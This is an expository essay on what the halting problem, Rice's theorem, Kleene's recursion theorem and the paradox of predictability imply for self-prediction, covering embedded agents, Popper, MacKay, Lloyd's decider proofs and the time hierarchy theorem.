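# Limits on self-prediction and self-control: what Turing's and Rice's theorems imply for agents that are part of the world they model

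## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and what they say about a system that models itself

Computability theory is the part of mathematical logic that studies which questions a computer program can answer, however long it takes. Its most famous result is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing with proving this in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to practically every question about what programs compute.

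Many writers have drawn a broader conclusion from these theorems, that a self-referring system which sees only part of its own situation cannot predict or control itself. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who ties Turing's proof to an old argument against perfect introspection: if you could work out what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else. In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), the physicist Stephen Hawking argued that we and our models are part of the universe we describe, so a physical theory refers to itself and one might therefore expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, holds that any part with a working role in an undecidable system inherits the undecidability, which limits what anyone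 inside the system can model. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes directly from the halting problem that computers cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before executing them. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines logical incompleteness with finite precision to argue for limits on what an agent can establish about its own foresight.

These are different claims that rest on different assumptions. Whether any of them follows depends on exactly what the theorems prove, so the proofs come first.

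### Programs as data

A program is a text, so programs can take programs as input. Turing made this precise in his 1936 paper *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He wrote each machine's instruction table as a string of seven different signs and replaced each sign with a digit from 1 to 7, so that every machine has its own whole number. For example, a machine with four instructions that prints 0 and 1 alternately, with a blank square after each, has the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

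Turing then described a single "universal" machine that takes the description of any other machine and computes what that machine would compute. A general-purpose computer does the same. A program can therefore take any program's text as input, including its own. This alone creates no paradox; a spell checker, for example, can check the file that contains its own source code.

### The proof that halting is undecidable

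A decider for the halting problem would be a program D that takes a program p and an input x, always halts, and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever on x. In the modern proof, we assume that D exists and use it as a component of another program.

1. Build a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. The first thing q does is run D on the pair (p, p), which amounts to the question whether p halts when it receives its own text.
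2. If D outputs "yes", q enters an endless loop. If D outputs "no", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. Inside q, D now receives the pair (q, q).
4. If D outputs "yes, q halts on q", then q loops, and D is wrong. If D outputs "no", then q stops, and D is wrong again.

Anyone who had D could write q in a few lines, but q cannot exist without contradiction, so D cannot exist. This diagonal argument gives a supposed universal predictor a case built to do the opposite of what it predicts. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) distinguishes internal self-reference, where the construction pairs p with p's own text, from external self-reference, where q runs on q. Less obviously, the proof also requires that q can run D and act on the result.

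Given the text of any candidate for D, the argument yields a specific input, the pair (q, q), on which the candidate gives a wrong answer or no answer.

The halting problem and its self-referential proof do not appear in this form in Turing's paper, as Hamkins and Nenu show. The paper never uses the word "halt", and its machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The self-referential argument is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the phrase "halting problem" is in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second question is a close variant of halting, since printing the symbol can be treated as halting, so Hamkins and Nenu write that Turing "essentially proved" that the halting problem is undecidable.

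The modern proof that the halting problem is undecidable builds a machine that does the opposite of what a tester predicts. In Turing's original proof, the machine instead gets stuck trying to compute its own output. Suppose a tester could recognise the good machines, meaning those that print infinitely many digits. We could then build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, testing whether each one describes a good machine. When it finds the nth good machine, it computes that machine's nth digit and prints it. Each of these steps finishes, so the new machine prints infinitely many digits and is itself good. But eventually it reaches its own number. If it is the nth good machine, it must now compute its own nth digit, and its instruction for doing so is to compute that same digit. It never finishes this step, so it prints only finitely many digits. This contradicts the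 conclusion that it is good, so the tester cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. Let φₚ be the function that the program p computes, so φₚ(x) is the output of p on input x if p halts on x, and is undefined otherwise. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function, so if φₚ = φ_q, either both p and q have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

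The property "returns 7 on at least one input" is semantic and non-trivial. "Contains the digit 7 in its text" is not semantic, because two programs with different texts can compute the same function. "Runs for more than a hundred steps on input 0" is not semantic either, because a slow program and a fast one can compute the same function. This last property is also easy to decide, by running the program for a hundred steps and checking whether it has halted.

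Rice's theorem: *for every non-trivial semantic property, no program decides correctly, for all programs, which of them have it.*

The usual proof is a reduction showing that a decider for the property would give a decider for halting, which does not exist. Let *loop* be a program that never halts on any input, and assume that *loop* lacks the property. (If *loop* has it, we can use the negation of the property instead, since swapping a decider's yes and no answers gives a decider for the negation.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program g has it. Suppose that E decides the property, and take any program p and input x. We can then build a program t that, on input y, first runs p on x and discards the output, then runs g on y and returns the result.

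If p halts on x, then t always gets past its first stage and computes exactly what g computes, so t has the property. If p runs forever on x, then t never gets past the first stage, whatever y is, so it computes the same function as *loop* and lacks the property. E's output on t therefore shows whether p halts on x. We only have to write t's text and give it to E, not run t. For example, if the property is "returns 7 on at least one input" and g is a program that always returns 7, then a program that could detect this property in every program could also be used to decide whether any program halts on a given input.

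Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved undecidability in a different way, which shows another cause of it. He worked with the sets of numbers that programs list, and with recognisers. A recogniser for a property must eventually identify every program that has the property, but may never reach a verdict on the others. Rice showed that if a property with a recogniser holds of any set, it also holds of some finite set and of every set that contains that finite set, including the set of all whole numbers. A decider for a non-trivial property would provide recognisers for both the property and its negation, so both would hold of the set of all whole numbers, which is impossible. Intuitively, a recogniser must accept a program after a finite time, when the program may still have more output to come, and in general reading the program's text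 cannot make up for the missing output.

### Programs that obtain their own text

The proof of Rice's theorem by reduction uses self-reference only indirectly, through the halting theorem. Kleene's second recursion theorem makes the self-reference explicit and gives a shorter proof. According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010), Kleene stated and proved the recursion theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short 1938 note.

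Fenner's *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024) states the recursion theorem: for any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that on every input w behaves as A does on the pair (text of R, w). In effect, a programmer may write "let r be my own source code" anywhere in a program, and a program that does this exists.

The construction uses an auxiliary program F. Given the text of a program M, F writes, but does not run, a program that takes an input w and has two steps. The first step runs M on M's own text to get a result r, and the second runs A on (r, w). R is the program F writes when given its own text. R's first step therefore runs F on F's text, which produces the text of R. So when R reaches its second step, r is R's own source code. If A is the task "output your first input", R prints its own source code.

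The second proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem. Suppose again that E decides some non-trivial semantic property, that a has the property and that b lacks it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that, on input w, obtains its own text and runs E on it. If E outputs "R has the property", R then runs b on w, so R computes the same function as b and lacks the property. If E outputs "R lacks the property", R runs a on w, so R computes the same function as a and has the property. E is wrong about R in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that E decides the property.

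Here R and E both have a complete and correct description of R. E still fails because R can run E before acting.

Self-reference without that last move is often harmless. Fenner gives a program for factorials that obtains its own text, runs itself on n − 1, and multiplies the result by n. This is a kind of self-prediction, and it works because each call handles a smaller case and the chain ends at zero. Another exercise is a program that runs itself on the input it has just received, so it never finishes. A third runs itself on the same (empty) input and is written to do the opposite of whatever comes out. It also runs forever, so it never gets an answer to contradict, and no paradox arises.

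The text inside a self-printing program shows that a description can be part of the thing it describes and still be complete and consistent, which weakens Hawking's analogy. Hawking also argues in his lecture, without relying on the analogy, that storing information takes energy and that too much information in one place collapses into a black hole. This limits memory, whether a system is modeling itself or something else.

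### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every member of an infinite class, but they have no bearing on any one member. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether the Goldbach program halts. The question is therefore decidable in the technical sense, which requires only that a program giving the right answer exists.

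This doesn't show which of the two is right. Finding that out takes a mathematical argument, which differs from program to program. Rice wrote right after his theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Turing had made a similar remark about the sequence that records which numbers describe good machines. As far as he knew, one might be able to calculate any assigned number of its figures, "but not by a uniform process".

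No machine can predict all programs, but a machine can still predict that some programs will stop. A program without loops or backward jumps stops after at most as many steps as it has lines, and a simple check of its text shows this in advance. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* is therefore wrong to infer from the general limit that machines can't predict their own programs.

A question about a single machine can still be undecidable if it covers infinitely many inputs. Davis's 1958 version of the halting problem concerned one fixed machine at a time. For a universal machine, this version is as hard as the general halting problem, because the input can contain any program. Claims about agents often take this form. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a theorem that for every autonomous agent, in the paper's sense, there is some property that the agent and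 its environment may or may not ever reach, and whether they will is undecidable. The paper calls a question decidable only if one program answers it correctly for every starting state. If the question is limited to the agent's actual starting state, it is again decidable, because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct.

The halting theorem also requires unlimited memory. A closed, deterministic machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, where the n bits include everything that affects what it does next, such as its place in its program. If it has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has passed through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so some state has occurred twice. Each state determines the next, so the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps, or eight steps if it has three bits, therefore shows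 whether it ever halts.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that even without a limit on memory, one can eventually recognise a program that halts or one that has started repeating itself exactly. The intractable cases are the programs that run forever without repeating. A limit on time also removes the difficulty. In *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin observes that you can find out whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year.

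Every physical computer has finite memory, so whether it halts is decidable in principle. A checker can simulate the machine and count its steps until it either halts or has taken more steps than it has possible states, in which case it is looping. But a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks, because it must hold a copy of that machine's n bits and a step counter, so a machine cannot run this check on itself. Undecidability therefore doesn't apply to finite machines, but limits on time and memory have much the same effect.

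Requiring every program to halt on every input does not by itself remove the limit. Rice proved that his theorem still holds under this restriction, and noted that it holds even for primitive recursive functions (roughly, those that can be programmed using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins). Anyone can compute such a program's output for a particular input, but there is no general method for determining whether it outputs 7 for at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

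Bulin's inheritance principle also leaves out unlimited repetition. The theorem concerns a whole A and a part B whose outputs satisfy f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), ψ(x)), with z and ψ computable. If f_A is not computable, then f_B cannot be computable either. This is correct and follows easily from the textbook fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function. But the formula describes a whole that uses the part's output only once. A universal machine uses its instruction table at every step. The table is a finite list that anyone can look up, yet the halting question for the whole machine is undecidable. Bulin's broader conclusions about modelling from within depend on the claim that every working part of an undecidable system is itself undecidable, which this example shows is false.

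The theorems also rule out only checkers that must answer every question. A correct checker is easy to write if it may output "don't know". For example, a checker can run a program for a thousand steps and output "halts" if the program halts in that time, "never halts" if an exact state recurs, and "don't know" otherwise. It is never wrong. Suppose the contrary program q loops if such a checker outputs "halts" on q, and stops if it outputs "never halts" or "don't know". Either definite output would be false, so a checker that always stops and never errs must output "don't know", and q stops. A person who trusts the checker can therefore work out that q halts. The diagonal argument shows only that such a checker must output "don't know" for some programs.

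Compilers have worked under the limits set by Rice's theorem for decades. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that the theorem limits what one can verify before a program runs, and that type systems recover guarantees by restricting how programmers may write their programs. As a result, a strict type checker rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose faulty line would never have run. Anyone who wants to check an AI program for harmful behaviour before running it must likewise either restrict the programs or accept that the check will sometimes return "don't know".

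### Agents inside the world they model

In all these proofs, the checker has the program's full text and input. An agent acting in the world usually has less information. Under partial observability, the signals it receives do not determine the state of the system it acts on. For example, a delivery robot cannot tell which floor it is on from a camera image of a hotel corridor with identical doors. This lack of information arises whether or not the robot is part of the system it is trying to learn about.

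An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. This concept connects missing information to self-reference. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her brain and her choice of action are both part of what she has to reason about.

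Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of an agent like Emmy. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. They warn that these characteristics are entangled. Most formal theories of rational action describe Alexei. Their chief example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

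Emmy can't hold an exact model of the world because it would be too large. The model would have to include her in every detail, and therefore include itself. As Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This is consistent with the recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain its own complete text, because that text is fixed and may be short. The state of the running machine, however, changes at every step and takes up all the available memory, so a full copy of it leaves no room for anything else.

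*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) isolates this problem of size. In its model, a system's record of itself holds only a coarse label z. Two physical states, x₁ and x₂, can share a label and still develop differently, so the system cannot tell from its record which future it is heading for. The paper attributes the limit to this coarse-graining and explicitly not to logical paradox. The distinction is sound, because a finer record would separate x₁ from x₂, even if it left other pairs unseparated, whereas the halting decider already has the full text of q and could not do better with more.

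Emmy's other problem is closer to Turing's. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to drawing an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and then build the road so that the map is wrong. Knowing more about the builders does not help the mapmaker, because they will depart from any map the mapmaker draws.

The popular claim therefore conflates four things that can vary separately: whether a system is predicting itself, whether information is missing, whether the computation has any limit on time and memory, and whether the predicted system receives the prediction. The halting proof involves self-reference, unlimited computation and a program that receives the prediction about itself, but no missing information. The coarse self-model case requires only that a system lack information about itself.

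Whether the prediction arrives is the easiest of the four to overlook. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if you decide to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells you, either the predictor is inaccurate or it does not tell you its prediction. They also describe a construction, the reflective oracle, that avoids the problem by answering at random where any definite answer would refute itself. Withholding the prediction does not protect the halting decider D, because D is a program and q contains a copy of it, so q can compute the prediction itself. A predictor is safe from q only if q cannot reproduce it, for instance because the predictor is too large or too slow for q to run, or uses data that q does not have.

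## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

The program q in the halting proof has to compute a prediction before it can do the opposite. A machine can be far simpler if someone gives it the prediction. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. They mostly agree about what the machine does but disagree about what follows from it.

### The box with two lamps

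In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a box with a red lamp and a blue lamp, exactly one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor must press a red or blue button to match the lamp it expects to light. A sensor registers which button was pressed, and at noon a simple circuit lights the lamp of the other color. The predictor knows how the circuit is wired and what it is for, knows all the laws of physics, and has as much computing power as it needs. The universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every later time.

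A predictor announces which of two lamps will light, red or blue, by pressing the button of that colour. Each button is wired to light the lamp of the other colour, so neither announcement can be correct. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write this as an equation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let P be the announced colour and A the colour of the lamp that lights. A correct announcement requires P = A, but the wiring makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

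This proof does not require Turing machines or unlimited running time. It is also stronger than the halting theorem in one respect. The halting proof constructs a different program for each candidate predictor to get wrong, but here any announced prediction about the same single event, whether one lamp lights at a particular noon, will be wrong.

Suppose a second observer watches which button the predictor presses, then writes the other colour on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. She is right every time, but to write the slip before 11:59 she would need to know which button the predictor will press. Rummens and Cuypers therefore add a default: a predictor that finds no solution always announces the same colour, say blue. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out well in advance that the red lamp will light. The predictor could seal a correct slip in an envelope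 of its own and then press the blue button. It knows which lamp will light, but it can't announce this correctly by pressing either button.

The machine can act against a prediction only if the prediction reaches its mechanism. Keeping the prediction secret from people makes no difference. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar box with red and green lights that responds to predictions only in a particular form. If the box has buttons but no microphone, the observer can shout "red" across a crowded room and still be right.

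The contrary box follows one of four possible rules for responding to an announcement:

| Rule | Lamp after "red" | Lamp after "blue" | Correct announcements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrary | blue | red | none |
| Obedient | red | blue | both |
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Always blue | blue | blue | "blue" |

An announcement is correct exactly when the rule maps it to itself, which makes it a fixed point of the rule. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses a function without a fixed point as the general ingredient of such arguments and calls it a "diagonal-switch" function. In Ismael's version, which has no delay between prediction and event, a screen must display "yes" or "no" to say whether its answer will be "no". Either answer is false. If the question is instead whether its answer will be "yes", either answer is true.

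Most of the possible rules for reacting to an announcement allow at least one correct announcement. Three of the four rules in the table do. With n lamps, the share of rules that allow none is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is a quarter for two lamps and rises towards about 37% as n grows. Rummens and Cuypers, by contrast, expect that a system that reacts to predictions about itself will generally allow no correct one, and they regard the obedient box as an exception. The count doesn't show how often each kind of rule occurs in the world, but it does show that a system can react to predictions without making all of them fail. Public forecasts, for example, can come true when people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast.

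### Popper on machines that describe themselves

The philosopher Karl Popper published two papers in 1950 under the title "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". He wanted to show that classical systems, like quantum ones, can be unpredictable. A machine that calculates the future is itself a physical system, so a complete prediction would have to include the machine's own future.

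One difficulty with self-prediction is that describing things takes time. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* recounts Popper's comparison with Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel. Shandy could publish two volumes of his autobiography a year, but they would cover much less than a year of his life, so he falls further behind the longer he writes. Suppose a machine needs k hours to describe one hour of its own operation. After t hours it has described t/k hours and is t(1 − 1/k) hours behind. If k is 2, the backlog is 12 hours after one day and 24 hours after two. To predict itself, the machine must get ahead, which requires k to be less than 1. But it must also describe the steps it takes to produce the description, and if each of those needs at least one further step to describe it, the machine can never get ahead.

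That condition does not hold for every machine. A program could print the line "I will print this line again in one second" once a second, forever. Each line is a correct prediction of the program's next output, and together with the time of the first printing it implies the times of all later printings. Popper's difficulty arises for a machine that has to describe its operation step by step and has no shorter description.

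Popper also argued that a machine cannot hold enough information about itself to predict itself accurately. Rummens and Cuypers class this and the describing problem as limits on what a predictor can know. They set both aside because they want a result that holds even for a predictor without such limits. The lamp box provides such a result, because its predictor fails even with unlimited memory.

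Another of Popper's arguments relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness results, which show that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer therefore cannot predict whether it will later be able to settle the consistency of the information it holds at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that responds to all such questions with an error message. Its physical behaviour would then be easy to predict, even though the mathematical question remained unanswered.

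Popper's remarks about interaction are closer to the lamp box. According to Takács, Popper argued that once a system acquires information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour, so the predictor would have to predict itself too. Popper wrote that avoiding this completely would require a "one-way membrane" that lets information reach the predictor but lets nothing travel back. Rummens and Cuypers agree that no such membrane can exist, but point out that we can often ignore the predictor's influence. For example, an astronomer's calculations have some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but not enough to spoil a prediction of its orbit.

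### MacKay on predictions that an agent need not accept

The brain researcher Donald MacKay applied this reasoning to human choice in a 1960 paper, "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. In the version from his 1967 lecture, a computer obtains all the relevant facts about someone's brain without disturbing it and predicts what the person will do. The argument does not require the person to try to defy the prediction.

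Suppose the computer predicts that Peter will choose tea. If it based this prediction on Peter's brain before he heard it, believing the prediction changes his brain and may make the prediction out of date. The computer might allow for this and find a prediction that will be correct if Peter believes it. But if he rejects it, his brain will be in a different state and he may choose coffee, in which case he was right to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction that Peter would be right to believe and wrong to reject, so the choice is logically indeterminate until he makes it.

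Peter's case differs from the lamp box, for which no announcement is correct. There may well be a prediction about Peter that would come true if he believed it. MacKay argues that Peter would not necessarily be mistaken if he didn't believe it.

Peter Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticised MacKay's position in papers of 1970 and 1972. According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if its truth did not depend on whether the agent had received or believed it. Statements about future human actions then have no truth value, which is the result MacKay wanted. Evans and Landsberg objected that this notion of truth begs the question. What the agent hears and believes is among the causes of what the agent does, and the truth of an ordinary statement about the future may depend on the causes of the event it describes.

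The objection seems right. Suppose Peter's friends are planning a surprise party. "Peter doesn't know about the party" is true, and every guest can know it, but nobody can tell Peter without making it false. That doesn't mean the sentence lacks a truth value. MacKay identified a real limit on what Peter can be obliged to believe, but it doesn't restrict what his friends can know about him.

Takács revives MacKay's argument for a person who reads a prediction of his own decision on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain state, which can make the prediction obsolete. Takács concludes that self-prediction is impossible, but a change of brain state is not enough to show this. If the monitor shows that someone will take an umbrella and it is pouring, she will probably take it. In that case, the prediction of her choice is correct, even though a prediction of the exact state of every neuron would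 have been wrong. The prediction of her choice would fail every time only if she reacted like the contrary box, which is wired to turn each prediction into a different choice.

### When the machine works out the prediction for itself

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven published a version of the puzzle in which the predictor keeps its prediction secret. The contrary agent has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so it calculates the prediction itself and does the opposite. As in the halting proof, secrecy does not prevent the prediction from failing.

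Speed also matters in Scriven's version. Several early critics, including David Lewis and I. J. Good, treated the paradox as a question of which side calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed stops mattering if the predictor must commit itself at a definite time, such as 11:59, that leaves the machine long enough to react. This works for announced predictions, but Scriven's agent must still finish its own calculation before noon. If the predictor and the agent each work by simulating the other step by step, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. At noon the agent therefore has no prediction to contradict, much as the machine in Turing's original proof gets stuck when it tries to compute its own digit.

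Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the paradox rests on Turing's theorem. According to Takács, who endorses the argument, any predictor, even a disembodied one outside the universe, must use some procedure to make its predictions. If a machine inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can do the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The paradox therefore requires neither an announced prediction nor a predictor inside the universe.

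Rummens and Cuypers had claimed that an external observer with perfect knowledge always predicts correctly. They reasoned that if the external prediction P* is always correct, then P* = A, where A is the machine's action. A machine that did the opposite of P* would have A = not-P*, and so A = not-A, which means no such machine can exist.

The two arguments are compatible, and together they show that an external predictor that is always right must use a procedure that no machine inside can complete in time to act on the result. Such procedures can exist. If a universe starts in a finite state and develops step by step according to computable rules, an outside observer can simulate it up to noon and see which lamp lights. A machine inside could attempt the same simulation, but it could not finish in time to light the other lamp, because the simulation would then be wrong. Takács's conclusion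 that no deterministic system can ever be predicted is therefore mistaken. Turing's theorem applies to the outside observer when the question has no deadline, such as whether the blue lamp will ever light.

Computability makes no difference when predictions are announced. The physicist Seth Lloyd appeals to the halting problem to explain why people cannot know their decisions in advance. Ismael replies that someone who had simulated her own decision could use the result to decide otherwise, even if the halting problem were solvable.

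### Undetermined, unknowable or impossible to announce

In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink asks whether the indeterminacy of a choice is ontic, epistemic or logical (roughly, whether it lies in the world, in our knowledge or in the logic of the situation). The lamp box lets us similarly separate three conclusions people have drawn from the paradox: that the world is not deterministic, that nobody can know the event in advance, and that nobody can correctly announce it to the system itself.

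The box gives no reason to doubt determinism as ordinarily defined, which requires only that earlier states and the laws fix later ones. The box is assumed to work this way at every step, and its perfect record depends on a reliable mechanism. If it chose its lamp by a random coin toss, announcements would be right about half the time. Ismael notes that Newton's laws plainly allow someone to build the contrary version on a tabletop. Takács, following Popper, treats "scientific determinism" as equivalent to predictability, and a single unpredictable event refutes determinism only on that definition.

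The box also does not show that the event is unknowable to everyone. Scriven inferred that the available information must imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what a particular predictor can derive and physically produce. The information implies that the predictor will press blue and that the red lamp will light. An outside observer can draw that conclusion, and so can the predictor if it keeps the conclusion away from the sensor.

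A predictor inside the universe may not know the future for other reasons too. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of everything in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael argues that determinism does not make such an intelligence possible inside the universe. Nothing travels faster than light, so at 11:59 the predictor cannot have received any signal from events happening elsewhere at that moment. Light from events within about 18 million kilometres can still arrive by noon and affect what happens. Newton's physics has no such speed limit, but even there a list of past events fixes the future only if the list is complete, and Ismael argues that no observer inside the universe can establish that it is.

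This lack of information affects sealed and announced predictions alike, but it does not explain the failure at the lamp box, where the predictor fails even if it has every relevant fact. Ismael attributes that failure to the prediction being one of the causes of the predicted event. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers the existing solutions inadequate and the paradox more serious than earlier writers thought. That dispute is about what would happen if a Laplacean intelligence met a contrary device, and it does not affect the simpler result that both possible announcements to the box are false.

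So the argument supports only the conclusion about announcements, and only if the announcement reaches the mechanism early enough and in a form it responds to, and the mechanism's rule has no fixed point. David Wolpert later proved more general limits for predictors inside a universe. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox shows only the obvious fact that one cannot predict something while acting to disprove one's own prediction. That is a fair description of the lamp box. In purely physical terms, pressing a button lights the lamp of the other colour, which is not paradoxical.

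The sealed envelope works only if the predictor and the contrary system are separate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) mentions a variant in which both are the same person, Bob, who is very good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he finally predicts. Bob can't hide the prediction from himself, because he learns it by making it.

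## A decision-maker who tries to compute her own decision in advance

Unlike Bob, most people who wonder what they will decide aren't trying to defy their own predictions. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that they still cannot in general know their decision beforehand, because working it out takes at least as much computation as deciding. One of his two proofs adapts the halting proof, and the other works even when every decision has a deadline. Lloyd presents them as a precise form of what Popper and MacKay had suggested about self-prediction, although neither proof relies on MacKay's point that believing a prediction changes the brain.

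### Deciders that may never answer

A decider, in Lloyd's sense, takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no. He assumes that a Turing machine could in principle simulate the process, since computers can simulate the known laws of physics. We can then number the deciders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the problems in the same way. Let d(k) be decider d's answer to problem k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If she deliberates forever, d(k) is undefined. A perfect predictor would compute this function:

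f(d, k) = d(k) if d answers problem k, and F (for "fail") if she never does.

No program computes f, because one that did would output F exactly when d runs forever on k, and so would decide the halting problem. Lloyd stresses that this does not depend on determinism, since the result is the same for deterministic, probabilistic and quantum deciders.

As with halting, the difficulty comes entirely from deciders who never answer. That is a strange basis for a claim about someone choosing lunch, who will certainly decide within a limited time. Lloyd acknowledges that uncomputability assumes unlimited time and memory, and he cites work suggesting that programs that run for a very long time before halting are rare. His second proof therefore gives every decider a time limit.

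### Decisions with a deadline

The time limit is T steps, where T is a computable function that grows with the combined length of the descriptions of the decider and the problem. If the decider has not answered after T steps, her silence counts as no. Lloyd's example is a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point and so must fight. The function to predict is now:

h(d, k) = d(k) if d answers problem k within T steps, and 0 otherwise.

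This function is computable because a predictor can run d on k for T steps and report her answer, or 0 if she hasn't given one. But this takes at least as long as the decision itself. Could a faster predictor always finish within T steps?

Suppose a program P does this for every decider and every problem. The table shows what it might output for the first three of each. Decider 2 is still deliberating about problem 2 at the deadline, so her entry there is "no".

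| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Diagonal, flipped | no | yes | no |

The bottom row gives the answers of a contrary decider. On problem k, she runs P to find out what decider k answers to problem k, and then gives the opposite answer. She therefore disagrees with decider 1 about problem 1, with decider 2 about problem 2, and so on through the infinite list. If P always finishes in time, so does she, apart from the few steps she needs to copy k and flip the answer. She is therefore a decider who meets the deadline, so she has a number on the list, say e. On problem e, P must output her answer, but her answer is the opposite of P's output. This is a contradiction, so any correct general predictor must sometimes take longer than T.

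The slow predictor does exist, so we can build the contrary decider from it. On problem e, she is still waiting for its output when her time runs out, so her answer counts as no. The slow predictor eventually outputs "no", which is correct, and she then says yes, too late for it to count. Anyone who knows that the predictor is always right could have worked out her answer without running anything, because if she answered in time, she would make its prediction wrong. So even the case that defeats every fast general predictor can be easy for someone who reasons about it differently.

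### What it costs to simulate any machine

Lloyd takes the flipped diagonal from Hartmanis and Stearns's *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), which classifies infinite sequences of 0s and 1s by how fast a Turing machine can print them. For any computable time limit, some computable sequence takes longer to print. One can construct such a sequence by listing all the sequences that machines can print within the limit and flipping the diagonal.

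Their time hierarchy theorem shows how much extra time is enough for machines to print new sequences. Let T(n) and U(n) be two limits on the time for printing the first n digits of a sequence, both regular enough for a machine to count them off as it runs. If T(n)²/U(n) tends to 0 as n grows, then a machine can print some sequence within U that no machine can print within T. For example, a machine can print some sequence within n⁵ steps that no machine can print within n² steps, because (n²)²/n⁵ = 1/n, which tends to 0.

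The running time is squared because a single machine has to simulate every machine on the list. The machines on the list may have any number of tapes, while the machine that prints the new sequence has a fixed number. Hartmanis and Stearns store all the simulated tapes on one tape and sweep across the used part of it for each simulated step. Since the used part can grow with every step, the total number of steps needed to simulate T steps grows like 1 + 2 + 3 + … + T, or about T²/2. Simulating a thousand steps can take around 500,000 steps.

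Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), reduced this simulation time to about T log T by using a second tape. They divide the main tape into blocks that double in size with distance from a central column, where the simulation takes place. Most steps move only the symbols in the small blocks near the centre, and the large blocks rarely need rearranging. Simulating a thousand steps then takes roughly ten thousand steps, multiplied by some constant. This strengthens the time hierarchy theorem by replacing T² with T log T.

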